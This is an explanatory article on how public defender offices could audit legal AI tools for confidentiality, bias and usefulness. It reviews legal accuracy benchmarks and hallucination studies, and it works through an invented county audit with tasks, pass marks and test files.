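# Auditing legal AI tools for confidentiality, bias and usefulness in public defense

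## What public defenders would use AI for, and what an audit has to settle

In the United States, the government pays public defenders to represent people who are accused of crimes and cannot afford a lawyer. Software companies sell these lawyers artificial intelligence (AI) tools that transcribe recordings, search case files and summarize evidence, and some offices already use them. Before an office puts a client's files into such a tool, it needs to know whether the tool keeps them confidential, whether it works equally well for different clients, and whether it can handle the long, messy material of a real case. At present, an office mostly has to rely on the vendor's claims. An audit, which tests a particular tool against requirements set in advance, would give the office better evidence.

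### The evidence and the hours

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees the right to a defense lawyer. In *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), the Supreme Court held that states must supply one to defendants who cannot pay. States and counties do so in three ways: they run an office with salaried lawyers, appoint private lawyers case by case, or contract with lawyers and firms. *California Public Defense Workloads and Staffing* (Brink, Charles and colleagues, 2025) describes these arrangements for the state's legislature. Under any of them, the lawyer has a duty to review the prosecution's evidence, even when the case ends in a guilty plea.

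Discovery is the evidence the prosecution must hand to the defense, such as police reports, recordings and phone data. Braun, Wright and Turner (2025), in *Defense Use of Digital Discovery in Criminal Cases*, counted the files in 15,236 felony cases from one Texas county. The average case had 33 files. Drug cases averaged about 20 and homicides almost 300, including about 35 videos and 33 audio recordings. The share of cases with at least one video file rose from 14% in 2018 to 68% in 2020.

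Few defenders have the hours for this. A 2023 national workload study estimated that a lawyer needs 248 hours for a murder case, 35 for a low-level felony and just under 14 for a low-level misdemeanor. At those rates, a full-time lawyer could handle only eight murder cases or 150 low-level misdemeanors a year. One California lawyer told Brink and colleagues about receiving roughly 2,000 misdemeanor assignments in ten months. A chief defender in the state calculated that the office had received 620 hours of body-camera footage per attorney over a year, or more than 15 weeks of full-time viewing for each. The California figures come from one lawyer and one office, and many of the attorneys interviewed could not say how many cases they had. But in the survey of chief defenders, 86% disagreed that they had enough trial attorneys for their adult criminal cases.

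So defense lawyers leave some evidence unopened. Braun and colleagues obtained logs from the online platforms through which prosecutors in four Texas counties shared discovery, covering 64,413 felony cases closed between 2018 and 2020. Depending on the county, the defense lawyer opened no files in 4% to 27% of cases. The logs count a downloaded video as accessed even if nobody watched it, so these figures understate how much evidence went unreviewed. Lawyers opened video least often. In a baseline robbery case, the researchers' estimates imply about a one-in-five chance that the lawyer opened a given video, compared with more than four in five for a given image.

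In the one county that had public defenders, they left the evidence untouched in 19% of cases, compared with 28% for appointed private lawyers and 27% for lawyers hired by the client. Volume is only part of the reason lawyers neglect evidence. Turner, Wright and Braun (2023), in *Neglected Discovery*, also list low pay, weak technical support, clients who want a quick resolution and, in some cases, a lack of diligence. Faster review would ease the problem of volume, but lawyers on a flat fee would still be unpaid for every extra hour.

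### Models and the products around them

Most of the available tools contain a language model, a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next word. The program can write an answer, a summary or a letter by repeating that prediction, as Clark (2026) explains in *Parity in Practice*, a white paper for defense lawyers from their national association. Related models include speech recognition, which turns recordings into text, and video models, which describe or search footage.

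Lawyers usually use a model as part of a larger product, which also includes a search function, storage and an interface. Two products built on the same model can differ in where they store files, how long they keep them and which staff can open them, and testing the model alone would not reveal those differences. Some models run only on the servers of the company that made them or of its partners. With an open model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers that training produces, so an office can run the model on its own computers.

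Many products use retrieval-augmented generation to answer questions. The system searches a document store for passages related to the question, and the model writes its answer from them. For a defender, the store might be the discovery in a single case. The lawyer can check the answer against the passages, which is an advantage over asking a model to answer from its training. But the search can miss the page that matters, or the model can misread a page that the search found.

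### What defenders told the Princeton researchers

*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a Princeton University study, gives the fullest account of what defenders themselves want from AI. The researchers interviewed 16 current or former public defenders and one investigator in 14 sessions between March 2025 and March 2026. Some participants worked in federal or state offices, two were private attorneys who took court appointments, and six were law professors. Each interview combined open questions with a realistic case to work through. In one, police stop a car over a broken tail light, search it without a warrant and find methamphetamine, and the body-camera audio has gaps at crucial moments.

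The researchers had expected to talk mainly about legal research. They learned from the first interviews that it was a modest part of a public defender's job, and they eventually sorted the work into five areas.

| Area of work | What it includes | Where participants saw a use for AI | What limits that use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence investigation | Police reports, body-camera footage, audio, other case records | Transcripts, summaries, finding moments in video, removing duplicates | Lawyers still check the output against the original |
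| Legal research and writing | Case law, statutes, scientific literature, motions | Surveys of the law across states, a first look at a new topic, editing | Every citation needs checking; offices often reuse old motions |
| Client communication and support | Explaining the process and plea options; help with treatment or school | Putting letters into plainer language, visual aids | Trust depends on personal contact; no clear use in social work |
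| Courtroom representation | Argument, witnesses, persuading judges and juries | Preparation, such as planning a cross-examination | Nobody can stop mid-argument to verify an answer |
| Defense strategy | Plea or trial, challenges to evidence, the story of the case | Brainstorming, listing pros and cons | Experience, local knowledge and the client's own wishes |

Evidence investigation stood out, with 16 of the 17 participants eager for help making sense of discovery. Transcription came up often because, as one state defender put it, "I read a lot faster than I can hear." Eight wanted a tool that could find a particular moment in a recording, such as when an officer reads a suspect the Miranda warning about the right to silence and to a lawyer, or when a warehouse door opens in six hours of video. Five mentioned removing duplicates or piecing records together, including one who had a case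 with more than 100,000 records.

Much of this enthusiasm comes from hope rather than experience. All the participants had tried AI tools, but 59% had not used them professionally. Three said their offices already used commercial AI for discovery, and one of them said a tool had saved two hours by showing where to fast-forward, though nobody measured the time saved.

Cheong and colleagues attribute defenders' limited use of AI to four barriers. The most practical is cost. A defender in a public agency described slow and uncertain approval for new technology, while a private attorney who takes appointed cases could not afford even a standard legal research subscription. Office rules are the second barrier. Some offices allow only AI from the established legal research companies, and others have no policy. One participant also found judges' orders on disclosing AI use too vague to follow because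 nobody agrees on what counts as generative AI.

All participants were most concerned about confidentiality, the lawyer's duty not to reveal information about a client's case without consent. They would not put identifying details into a system that their office had not cleared, and some prosecutors release sensitive files only on terms that rule out using AI. One attorney wished for "a closed universe", a tool that could take in everything about a case and let nothing out. Without one, the attorney had to withhold the details that would make the answers useful.

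The last barrier is the quality of the output. Nine participants called current results unhelpful or unreliable. One asked about the standard for ordering a mistrial and got back a decision in which an earlier mistrial was only part of the background. Another found citations to real cases that did not support the point. Most of these complaints concern legal research, but participants most want help with discovery, where fewer of them had tried AI. An office can therefore learn little from these complaints about whether a transcription or video tool would work.

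Proportions from a sample of 17 people do not generalize far. The researchers contacted more than 150 attorneys directly, but few replied, partly because government employees could not accept payment. Professors, who responded most, make up a third of the sample. The list of tasks is more reliable, since the five areas had stopped changing by about the tenth participant. A separate survey of prosecutors and defense attorneys by the law professor Jenia Turner found similar caution. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Turner on AI Discovery in Criminal Cases* (2026), they use AI selectively, where the risk seems low or where human review can contain it.

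Avoiding AI also has drawbacks. Clark reports that some prosecutors' offices are experimenting with AI systems for managing evidence while many defender offices have no access to comparable ones, and argues that defense lawyers have an ethical duty to use AI. Even if there is no such duty, an office that refuses every tool still has the unwatched footage.

### From vendors' promises to an audit

More than half of the Princeton participants mentioned specific commercial services, which defenders tend to regard as safer than public chatbots, but Cheong and colleagues are less sure. A vendor may promise to encrypt files and not retain them, but if its product passes them to a model that another company hosts, the office cannot easily tell whether they stay within a closed system. The researchers add that no public benchmark lets defender offices audit whether third-party models meet vendors'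 promises on performance and confidentiality. This is their own reading of the field, which interviews with defenders could not have established. They call for benchmarks that assess confidentiality, bias and utility across different kinds of data, as well as the accuracy of text.

Their preferred solution is an open model, which keeps evidence inside the office and avoids subscription fees, though someone has to buy and run the hardware. They also argue that defenders' tasks do not require the most advanced models. That may well be right for sorting documents, but it is much less obvious for twelve hours of dark, noisy video. An office can test this by running the same files through both kinds of system.

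Stammbach and Henderson, two members of the Princeton team, have since suggested that defenders can avoid much of the danger through their choice of task. In *Why Public Defense Should Incorporate AI Carefully* (2026), they argue that the risks defenders fear mostly come from chatbots and other systems that generate text, and they point to a tool they built with New Jersey's public defender that searches existing briefs and internal documents. Their argument is strong on invented case law, because a search returns documents already in the collection rather than generating new ones. It is weaker on confidentiality, because a system that searches client files has to hold or read them even if it generates no text.

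A benchmark compares systems by scoring them on a fixed set of tasks. Because every system runs the same tasks, the scores are comparable but do not describe any particular office. An audit examines one tool, in the version and with the settings an office would actually use, and records whether it met the requirement. If a benchmark ranks one speech model above another on telephone calls, the office still has to learn whether the product containing that model transcribes its own jail calls well enough to search, and what happens to the recordings afterwards. A public benchmark would reduce the work of such an audit by supplying tested tasks and scores from other systems for comparison. It could not replace the audit, because storage settings and access rights vary between installations.

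For a defender's office the audit has to settle three questions.

*Does client information stay protected?* The office must establish where files are sent, who could obtain them there, including by legal demand, and whether details from one client's case can appear in work on another's. The contract can settle part of this, but the rest requires testing, because a setting can be wrong even when the vendor made its promise in good faith.

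An audit has to settle whether the tool treats people evenly. Bias is not among the four barriers that Cheong and colleagues drew from their interviews, but they raise it themselves, based on research on models. They give the transcription of jail calls in African American English as one example of where bias could distort a case. A working lawyer would have trouble noticing this, because they see one client's transcript and never see how the tool would have transcribed the same words in another accent. Someone has to make that comparison deliberately to find the difference.

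*Does the tool help with real files?* The eagerness of the sixteen participants is evidence of demand, but a good demonstration on a short, clean recording is only weak evidence that a tool will help with real files. An audit must use test material that resembles discovery, with duplicates, bad audio and long stretches in which nothing happens. The tool must still save time once the checking that every participant considered necessary is included. What it overlooks matters as much as what it finds, because if the first automated pass misses the decisive minute of footage, a lawyer with 80 other open cases may never go back for it.

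## What legal accuracy benchmarks measure and what they leave out

The main legal benchmarks measure how often a system gives the right answer to a legal problem that lawyers have already solved. This is narrower than what a defender's office needs to know about confidentiality, bias and usefulness. The best-known benchmarks come from a group of academics, the testing company Vals AI, and Harvey, which builds AI for law firms. Their scores can help an office choose a model for legal research, but they provide little information about what happens to client files.

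### Short questions with known answers

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 tasks from 36 data sources, some of them written for the project by lawyers and law professors. The tasks cover six kinds of reasoning, such as spotting a legal issue, recalling a rule and interpreting a text. In one task, the model has to decide which body of law governs a contract. The prompt states that the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) covers sales of movable goods while the common law covers real estate and services, then describes a contract in which Alice sells Bob her bike. The right answer is the UCC, and only the answer is scored.

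Most of the tasks are this simple in form, and 112 of them have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed would get about half of those right. Contracts and corporate law are the subject of 116 tasks, while evidence law has only one, on hearsay. The texts are short because most models could read only a few pages at a time when the project began. Guha and colleagues also left out any question on which reasonable lawyers might disagree.

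Some benchmark answers depend on how one reads the question. Vals AI's *LegalBench* page gives the example of a model asked where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. Rules 4 and 5 both deal with notice, but a model that cited Rule 5 got no credit. The reference answer is Rule 4, because the question supposedly means notice of a new lawsuit.

On October 1, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the benchmark with 88.56%. Vals AI calls the overall score "largely saturated", meaning it barely separates the leading models any more. GPT-4 Turbo, which is several generations older, scored 80.46%.

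### Longer work, graded all or nothing

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to a lawyer's research. Fifteen practicing attorneys wrote and reviewed its 413 questions, spending about four hours on each. Every question comes with a model answer, supporting authorities and a rubric of yes-or-no criteria that a correct answer must meet. The benchmark tests an agent, which is an AI model that works in repeated steps and can use tools, in this case including web search and a database of court opinions.

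In the sample question, a Virginia trucking company leases two refrigerated trailers through a finance company. The compressors fail, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the trucking company stops paying. A system must say whether the trucking company can stop paying and whether the finance company is responsible for the defects. The answer to both is no, but to pass, the system must also meet 12 criteria and cite valid sources. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight valid authorities but failed because it missed one criterion. Kimi K2.6 also failed, since it cited nothing, although it met every criterion.

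Drozdov and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it meets every rubric criterion, a rule they call all-pass grading. They argue that an answer missing one exception or one controlling case can lead a lawyer to the wrong conclusion. In their paper, Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available rubric points but got only 42.9% of questions fully correct, which was still the highest score.

A language model, called the judge, grades other systems' output against the rubrics. The researchers first compared its verdicts with those of three attorneys on 341 criteria. The judge agreed with the attorneys' majority view 87.4% of the time, compared with 83.4% agreement among the attorneys themselves. This result reasonably supports using the judge, though its errors on about one criterion in eight add some noise to the rankings.

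By November 5, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had raised the top score on Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* leaderboard to 55.77%. The leaderboard uses 208 private questions. Three other models scored 55.29%, a difference of one question, so the order at the top means very little. Scores differed more between areas of law, with the models averaging 48.8% on health law and 27.8% on criminal law. The best model on criminal law scored 59.6%.

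The score also depends heavily on the tools the model can use. Without search, Opus 4.8's score fell from 42.9% to 8.7%. An office that buys a product with a high-scoring model but a different search system cannot assume it will get the published result.

Harvey's benchmark goes further by requiring a finished document. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks, each modeled on an assignment from a partner to a junior lawyer at a large firm. In one, the agent receives a folder of documents about the fictional $458 million purchase of a software company. It must find the contract clauses that take effect when the company changes hands, assess the risk to the deal and write a memo for the board. The agent must again meet every criterion in the rubric, which has 57 covering nine issues hidden in the files.

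On November 19, 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* leaderboard, which uses 120 private tasks from this benchmark. It met 96.30% of the criteria but completed only 27.08% of the tasks. Most of the gap arises because completing a task requires meeting all its criteria, and the public tasks average about 60 each. A system with an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all 60 only about one time in ten (0.963^60 ≈ 0.10). The actual completion rate is higher, presumably because the misses cluster in certain tasks.

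All-pass grading also magnifies mistakes in the rubric, because a single criterion that no system can meet makes the whole task impossible to pass. Harvey recently removed 17 such criteria. Vals AI then reran every model, and it warns against comparing the new scores with the old ones. Its scores are also not comparable with those in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), which uses that firm's own version of the benchmark.

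A high score on one of these benchmarks does not reliably predict a high score on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranks fourth on LegalBench with 87.40%, but 67th of 91 models on Legal Research Bench with 20.67%. Opus 4.8 scores almost four points lower than Gemini on LegalBench but more than twice as high on Legal Research Bench. If accuracy on short legal questions does not predict accuracy on long ones, an office has even less reason to expect it to predict other qualities, such as confidentiality or bias.

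### From the Stanford study to tests of products

The benchmarks above rank models rather than the products lawyers buy. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), which drew attention to this difference, is now mainly of historical interest. It reports on a test of legal research tools that used more than 200 questions. The vendors had advertised that their tools avoided hallucinations. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or facts, or if it described the law correctly but cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated more than 17% of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research more than 34%.

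The study tested products from spring 2024, so its figures don't measure what the same companies sell now. Newer benchmarks also check citations. Legal Research Bench fails any answer with an invalid source, and 4.3% of runs failed only for that reason. Thomson Reuters (2026), which owns Westlaw, has since described its own benchmark, which grades the finished document together with the record of what the system cited and whether each source supports the claim.

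Vals AI also began testing products against lawyers, and its first report, in February 2025, covered seven tasks. According to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*, one product, Vincent AI, beat the lawyers at analyzing transcripts. Of all the tasks in these tests, transcript analysis is the closest to reviewing a defender's discovery, but it starts from a written transcript, and defenders often have only the recording.

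A second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* study of legal research, put 200 questions to three specialized legal products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers who worked without generative AI. Vendors that had signed up for legal research in the first round declined to take part. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity for 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

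One question was whether California law gives a remedy "if a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The lawyers recognized that this was about selling securities and got full marks. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some took it to be about real estate. On other questions, the lawyers often lost points because their short answers left out parts of the reference answer, so their lower average reflects brevity as well as mistakes. The study also allowed no follow-up prompts, which is not how most people do research.

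### Six choices behind every score

Neel Guha, who led the work on LegalBench, has since examined how a benchmark's design affects its results. *There is no free benchmark*, which he published with Zhang and colleagues in July 2026, identifies six decisions every benchmark maker must make: what task to set, what data to use, how to run the systems, what to measure, which systems to include and how much to publish.

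The choice of test questions may explain a dispute over the Stanford results. The researchers found hallucinations in about a third of the Thomson Reuters tool's answers (33% in the July 2026 paper). The company responded with an internal error rate of 10%, the first it had released. Both numbers could be right, since the Stanford team deliberately wrote difficult questions and the company may have used more routine ones. But Thomson Reuters did not explain how it built its test, so Guha and colleagues conclude that nobody outside the company can tell. A defender's office would have needed to know which set of questions was more like its own before relying on either figure.

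A test can also be too easy to show much about a tool's ability. Paxton AI, a legal software company, announced accuracy above 94% on what it called the "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The task was to tell whether one court decision had expressly overruled another. Guha and colleagues point out that a program that only counts words, ignoring their order, gets almost every answer right on that data. Paxton's figure may be correct, but it is very weak evidence that a tool can handle cases where the overruling is less explicit.

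Benchmark scores also depend on how the tester runs the system. Google once reported that its Gemini model had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4 on a general knowledge benchmark, after using an unusual prompting method. When both models ran under the same conditions, GPT-4 scored higher. The number of runs matters too, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Vals AI asked each question in its product study at least three times, while the results in the Legal Research Bench paper come from a single run per question.

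An average score can hide poor performance on the cases that matter most. Guha and colleagues cite a model for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.87 overall but only 0.77 on patients who had not yet been treated with a chest drain, whose condition was still life-threatening.

A benchmark score may come from a different version of a system than the one on sale. Meta, for example, entered one version of its model in Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking, and released another. An office should ask a vendor which version produced an advertised score.

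Outsiders can check a public test for errors, but developers can train on its questions, deliberately or by accident. LegalBench's tasks are public, so some of today's high scores may reflect memorized answers. Vals AI has released only five of the questions in Legal Research Bench, which protects the rest from being used in training but prevents outsiders from checking them. A defender's office has less choice, because it could never publish test files made from real discovery.

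### Why accuracy does not settle the other questions

Better design would fix many of these problems, but even a perfectly designed accuracy benchmark would leave most of an office's questions unanswered. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field and divided evaluation into three parts: the model's result, the reasoning behind it, and constraints such as fairness and safety. They note that a model can get the result and the reasoning right and still be unfit for use. They also found that tests of the constraints still lack coverage of privacy risks.

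Their scheme is mainly about models, so an office buying a product can learn more by asking what a tester would have to examine to measure each property.

An accuracy score depends only on how a system's outputs compare with the correct answers, so two systems that give the same answers get the same score, however much they differ in other ways.

Accuracy scores usually treat "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. In the Vals AI product study, ChatGPT reported on eight questions that it could not find the right documents, though it sometimes answered from its training anyway. Drozdov and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether agents express uncertainty or defer to a human when they should. The distinction matters to defenders because a lawyer who is told that the tool doesn't know will go back to the file, but may stop searching after a confident guess.

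Confidentiality depends on the whole system and how data moves through it. A model could get the same accuracy score running on an office's own server as it does in a vendor's product that keeps a copy of every file.

Improving accuracy can weaken confidentiality. In the Legal Research Bench tests, models did far better with tools than without, and Opus 4.8 made eight or nine web searches per question through an outside company. Those searches exposed nobody because the attorneys had invented the facts. In a real case, the same searches could pass details of a client's situation to the search company without lowering the accuracy score.

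To measure bias, a tester has to compare how a system handles different inputs. In a hypothetical test of 100 items, 20 concern people from one group, and two tools each get 90 right.

| Items | Number | Tool A: errors | Tool A: error rate | Tool B: errors | Tool B: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the group | 20 | 8 | 40% | 2 | 10% |
| About everyone else | 80 | 2 | 2.5% | 8 | 10% |
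| All | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10 | 10% |

Both tools are 90% accurate, but Tool A is wrong 16 times as often about the group as about everyone else. The overall score doesn't show this difference, and a tester could find it in the individual results only if someone had recorded which items concerned the group. Even that breakdown would not prove that the tool reacts to group membership, because those 20 items might be harder for another reason, such as noisier recordings. To rule that out, a tester has to change only the demographic cue.

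Usefulness depends on a person working with the tool, so an output with more mistakes can be more useful than one with fewer. A list of moments in a body-camera video can save a lawyer hours even if a third of the entries are wrong, because each takes seconds to check. An error-free summary of the same video might save no time if the lawyer has to watch the whole recording to verify it.

According to Stanford HAI, the large law firm Paul Weiss spent nearly a year and a half testing an AI product without developing firm measures of its benefit, because checking the output took so much effort that any efficiency gain was hard to measure. The benchmarks mostly leave that effort out. In the tests by Drozdov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320 words per answer, while the attorneys' model answers averaged 536. A lawyer would have to read and verify the extra text. The Vals AI product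 study comes closest to counting this work. It took marks off answers that needed at least 15 minutes of correction, but only within one category, worth 10% of the score.

### Will better models fix the rest?

A reasonable objection is that these concerns matter only while models are mediocre. A system that never made mistakes could not make more of them about one group than another, and models are improving quickly. The best result on Legal Research Bench rose from 42.9% to 55.77% with models released in the second half of 2026.

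For bias, the objection is partly right, because higher accuracy limits how often a tool can be wrong about any one group. If a tool gets a share *e* of all items wrong, and a group accounts for a share *g* of the items, the group's error rate can be no higher than *e* divided by *g*. In the invented test, with 10% errors and a group making up 20% of items, the limit is 50%. If errors fell to 1%, the limit would drop to 5%. The leader on Legal Research Bench still fails 44% of questions, and at that rate every item for a group of this size could be wrong. The limit also applies only to the kinds of material in the test. If a benchmark includes no jail calls in a particular dialect, its results put no limit on errors in transcribing those calls. Some bias also involves no factual error, such as a harsher tone in summaries about some clients.

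A better model does not make confidential files safer, because it does not change who stores the files, how long they keep them or who can demand a copy. It may add to the risk of disclosure if its abilities lead an office to upload more material or to let it search the web unsupervised.

Better models are clearly more useful, but a lawyer can skip checking their work only when mistakes are rare enough to accept or easy enough to spot. If a system meets 96% of the criteria on Harvey's tasks but the lawyer cannot tell which 4% it missed, the lawyer still has to check its work.

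A newer version of a model can be worse at a given job. On the Vals AI leaderboard for legal research, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 48.08% and the later GPT-6 Sol scores 28.85%. The later model cost less than a quarter as much to run, so the drop may come from doing less work per question. Whatever the cause, an office would face the same drop if its vendor switched from the older model to the newer one without notice.

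A tool that protects every file and treats every client alike is still worthless if it invents case law or misses an officer's key statement. An office can use published scores to rule out weak candidates before spending time on an audit, and the scores are good evidence against any claim that a tool can do legal research unsupervised. Drozdov and colleagues say that their benchmark does not certify a system as fit for use. The scores also cover only written text and office documents. Most of the defenders in the Princeton study wanted help with discovery, much of which is audio and video, so an office will have to measure accuracy on that material itself.

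## Preparing the audit: tasks, test files, sample sizes and grading

Most of the work in an audit comes before anyone runs the tool. The office has to list the tasks, name the worst mistake in each, set pass marks, collect test files, decide how many it needs and choose who will grade the results. If it makes these choices after seeing some output, it can end up favoring the tool it already likes.

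The best published example is the evaluation of a brief-search tool that Princeton researchers built with New Jersey's public defender. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how they chose the task, collected questions from working defenders and graded the results. They tested legal research rather than discovery, so other offices can reuse their methods but can't rely on their scores.

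A fictional example, with invented figures, shows how these choices fit together. The public defender's office of Alder County has 20 lawyers and a backlog of recordings, and it is considering two tools. One is a commercial product that runs on the vendor's servers and can transcribe audio, search documents and find moments in video. The other is an open model that the office would run on its own server, with free software for transcription and search.

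### Tasks and worst errors

Clark advises defense lawyers to list the AI already in use in their offices, which also reveals tasks that nobody formally approved. Each task on the list must then be made specific enough to test. Roberts (2026), in *Critical Case Studies*, introduces a case study on public defenders from the Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank. The case study covers research, document review, motion drafting, discovery analysis and case preparation. "Discovery analysis" is too broad to test because it could mean transcribing a jail call or finding every text message from one phone. A testable task states the input and the expected output, such as "from all the body-camera video in this case, list each time an officer asks for consent to search".

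The New Jersey office tested one task before committing to it. Experienced defenders gave a small set of relevant briefs to NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from documents the user supplies, and asked it 100 questions. They found problems in 66% of the answers. Some cited invented or wrong sources, some missed a legal nuance, and others were incomplete, wordy or off the point. The 66% includes both dangerous answers and merely tedious ones, and it applies only to the version and briefs they used. The result still led the office to abandon generated answers and search its past briefs instead.

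The office also decided against searching all state and federal case law, because the search could return decisions that a higher court had since overturned. Returning an overturned decision is a good example of a worst error, the mistake that would hurt a client most if nobody caught it. An invented citation is another. Clark cites a count of at least 500 US cases, as of January 6, 2026, in which courts issued warnings or penalties over false case law generated by AI. A missed page of discovery is harder to catch than an invented citation, because a lawyer can look up the citation but nothing in the tool's output shows that a page was missed.

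Alder County leaves legal research out of its audit and settles on four tasks.

| Task | Worst error | Pass mark (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe jail calls | A wrong or missing word reverses what the client said | Keeps the meaning of at least 95% of key statements |
| Search a case's documents | The tool misses a page that helps the client | Finds at least 90% of the relevant documents |
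| Answer questions about a case file | The answer contradicts the file | At least 85% of answers correct, with the right page cited |
| Find moments in body-camera video | The tool misses the driver refusing a search | Finds at least 90% of the marked events |

### Setting the pass marks

The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) tells agencies to define success before a pilot begins, compare the tool with current practice and formally decide at the end whether to go ahead. One of its questions is "What magnitude of improvement would justify the investment?" Agencies cannot answer this with statistics, and no published standard establishes that finding 90% of events is enough.

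The office can start by comparing the tool with current practice. A tool that misses one event in ten looks poor compared with a lawyer who watches everything, but good if nobody would otherwise open the footage, which was common in the Texas discovery logs. The right comparison depends on whether lawyers would use the tool on footage they now ignore or instead of watching footage themselves.

Alder County adds three requirements that apply to every task. The tool must reveal no protected information in 300 attempts. Its error rate may differ between client groups by no more than five percentage points. It must also save at least 20% of review time, after counting the time lawyers spend checking its output. The office also decides that a good search score cannot make up for a leak.

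*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends preregistration, which means writing down and approving the test plan before collecting any data. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, writes for professional evaluators. For a county office, a dated memo signed by the chief defender would serve the same purpose.

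### Four sources of test files

The more closely test files resemble real cases, the more harm they can do if they escape.

| Source | Realism | Risk to clients | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public records | Good for briefs and motions, poor for raw discovery | Low, though the records name real people | Comparing tools on legal documents |
| Invented case files | Often too short and tidy | None | Leak tests and first trials of an outside product |
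| Anonymized closed cases | High for documents, lower for edited recordings | Moderate, because unusual facts can identify a client | The main test of search and questions |
| Live cases kept on site | Highest | Low outside the office if nothing leaves the server, but errors can reach a current case | A final trial of a tool on the office's own server |

Public records, like public benchmarks, may be in a model's training data. Invented files avoid this problem, and whoever writes them knows the right answers. The office can make the files less tidy by adding duplicates, bad scans and irrelevant pages.

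Closed cases need nearly as much protection as open ones, because the duty of confidentiality continues after a case ends. Recordings are especially difficult to anonymize. Changing a client's voice may hide who is speaking, but it also changes how hard the call is to transcribe. To test an outside transcription product, the office could use footage the police have already released, or have staff act out invented calls over a real jail phone line.

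The Council on Criminal Justice's *General-Purpose AI Tools in Criminal Justice Settings* (2026) advises against entering case details into an outside system until the agency has formally reviewed how the provider handles data. Alder County therefore starts both tools on public and invented files and keeps its anonymized closed cases on its own server until the vendor passes that review. Until then, the office can run only the open model on the closed cases, so it can compare the two tools only on the public and invented files.

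The office also needs a few files for trying out prompts and settings, and must leave these out of the final score. As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests using 70% to 80% of items for this tuning and the rest for the final test. An office buying a finished product has much less to tune, so it can reverse those proportions.

### How New Jersey built its test set

Over three rounds, experienced New Jersey defenders entered 194 searches into the tool and marked the paragraphs it returned as relevant or irrelevant. Many of the searches were unlike exam questions. One was just "803(c)(27)", the number of an evidence rule, and another asked whether a particular decision was still good law. Searches written as keywords failed most often, with 38% giving unhelpful results. A defender who typed "reverse 404b" wanted the rule for using someone else's past acts to clear a client, but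 the search models returned only the ordinary rule, which prosecutors use against defendants. A tester inventing neat questions would probably have missed these failures.

The office could not publish its internal documents, so the researchers built a public version. They kept 170 of the real searches, dropping any that contained personal information, and ran them against 856 public briefs and directives. Software narrowed the candidate paragraphs, and the researchers reviewed the best ones by hand, marking 543 as relevant.

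Recall@5 is the share of a query's marked paragraphs that appear in a search model's first five results. The best of the eight models tested, the open model Qwen3-Embedding-8B, reached only 37.08%. The true figure could be lower, since the software may have discarded relevant paragraphs before anyone saw them.

Extra training on existing legal datasets did not reliably help. The researchers trained four smaller models on LePaRD, which links passages in court opinions to the earlier decisions they quote, and all four got worse at the defenders' searches. One fell from 25.23% to 7.46%. After training on bar exam questions, three models improved by less than a point on the public copy and the fourth lost about four points, so the average fell slightly. Training on realistic artificial searches, with some legal reasoning added to each query, raised one small model to 36.26%, close to the score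 of the best model, which was much larger. A vendor's statement that its model was trained on legal data is therefore weak evidence that it suits defense work.

The models ranked in much the same order on the public copy as on the private set. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.79 for the eight original models and 0.82 across 20 versions with extra training. Those 20 versions came from only four models, so they are weaker evidence than 20 separate models would be. Still, another office could reasonably use the public copy to choose which search models to try first. Stammbach and colleagues warn that their data come from one office in one state and that others should check whether the results hold elsewhere.

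The scores carried over less well than the ranking. A model called NV-Embed-v2 scored 51.85% on the private set and 31.27% on the public one. It had an unfair advantage on the private set because the first version of the office's tool had used it. Defenders had marked only the paragraphs that version returned, so the model had already found every "right" answer for those searches. Alder County would make the same mistake if it built its answer key from the commercial product's output and used that key to judge the open model. Its lawyers should mark the relevant pages before running either tool, or combine the results of both and mark them without knowing which tool found each page.

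To anonymize the public copy, the researchers had a language model replace 147,044 names and other details. They then checked 50 paragraphs by hand. In the 25 that the model had left unchanged, they found no personal information. Of the replacements in the other 25, 67% were correct, 28% removed more than necessary, such as judges' names, and 5% removed legal terms by mistake. The anonymized text gave almost the same search results as the original, and no model's score changed by much more than a point.

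That is encouraging for anyone who fears that anonymizing files will spoil a test, but the safety check was small. Finding no misses in 25 unchanged paragraphs is consistent with a miss in about one in nine. That rate may be acceptable for documents already on the public record, but an office preparing closed case files for an outside vendor would need to read far more of the unchanged paragraphs, probably all of them.

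### Precision, recall and F1

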